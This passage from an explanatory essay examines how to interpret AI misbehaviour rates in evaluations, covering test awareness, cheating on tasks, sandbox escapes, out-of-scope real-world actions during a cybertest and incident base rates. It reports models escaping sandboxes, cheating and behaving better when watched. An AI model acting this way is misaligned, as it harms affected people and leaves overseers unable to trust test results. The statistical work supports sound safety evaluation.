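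Anthropic measured this effect in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by weakening the internal signals it used to represent fake or suspicious situations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Awareness of tests therefore explained part of its improvement but not all of it. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The mechanism doesn't matter for the rule of three, because the test results are too good either way.

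### What the failure rates of 2026 average over

Developers and testers published many failure rates in the second half of 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the sandbox rates below, which are Anthropic's. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the cheating rates from Gray Swan's tracker, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports those from AISI's tests.

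| Rate | Event | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 39% (Mythos 5) | The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | More than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | The agent cheated on its task | 25 Gray Swan scenarios |
| 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) | The model tried to get around the rules | 475 runs per model of AISI's cybersecurity tasks |

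None of these figures is an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Most of Anthropic's scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so a model that always tried to finish its task would have a very high rate. These scenarios are useful for comparing models under pressure. To turn 3.1% into a rate for real use, a developer would need to know how often real tasks create the same pressure.

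The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance, but the fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large for that. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. The two rates alone can't rule out that this awareness explains the whole fall. Mythos 5.2 would score 3.1% if it recognised 92% of the scenarios as tests, never used outside credentials in those, and was as willing as Mythos 5 to use them in the rest. Nothing shows that this happened, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests that awareness explains only part of such improvements.

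In one AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with its cybersecurity safeguards off and access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models were aware of the evaluation.

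Gray Swan's average covers only 25 scenarios, so repeating each many times would give a precise figure for those scenarios but not for others. If an agent behaved perfectly in 25 randomly chosen kinds of situation, it could still misbehave in up to 11% of all kinds. The choice of scenarios also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests but in 11% of tests in CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. It did very well on both compared with other models.

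In the tracker, as quoted by TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent has 100 independent opportunities and takes each with probability 0.8%, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. This may be tolerable for an agent that formats spreadsheets, as long as somebody checks the results, but it would be a poor record for one that maintains the monitoring of other agents.

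A failure rate also depends on which cases people include. After finding four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, a rate of one in 120 million. The first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, all from tests where Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Both rates are correct, but the wider search's rate is much lower, mainly because it includes a vast number of transcripts from other kinds of work, many of which probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

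### Sampling from real use

Developers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has based some scenarios on real internal transcripts and added realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than it can detect.

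Reviewers could also check real use by picking 10,000 past uses at random. The model can't have behaved better in those cases than in the rest, because nobody had chosen them when the model acted. If all 10,000 are clean, the rule of three applies again, and at most about 0.03% of uses in that period were failures. The model may behave differently because reviews happen, but that affects every use equally, so the estimate remains valid for as long as the reviews continue.

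The reviewers must be able to recognise a failure, which low-stakes alignment also requires. They also find failures only after the harm has happened, which is acceptable only when people can undo the harm and retrain the model. A period without failures is also weak evidence about a model whose behaviour depends on the date, because a model that fails only from 2032 onwards would pass every review until then.
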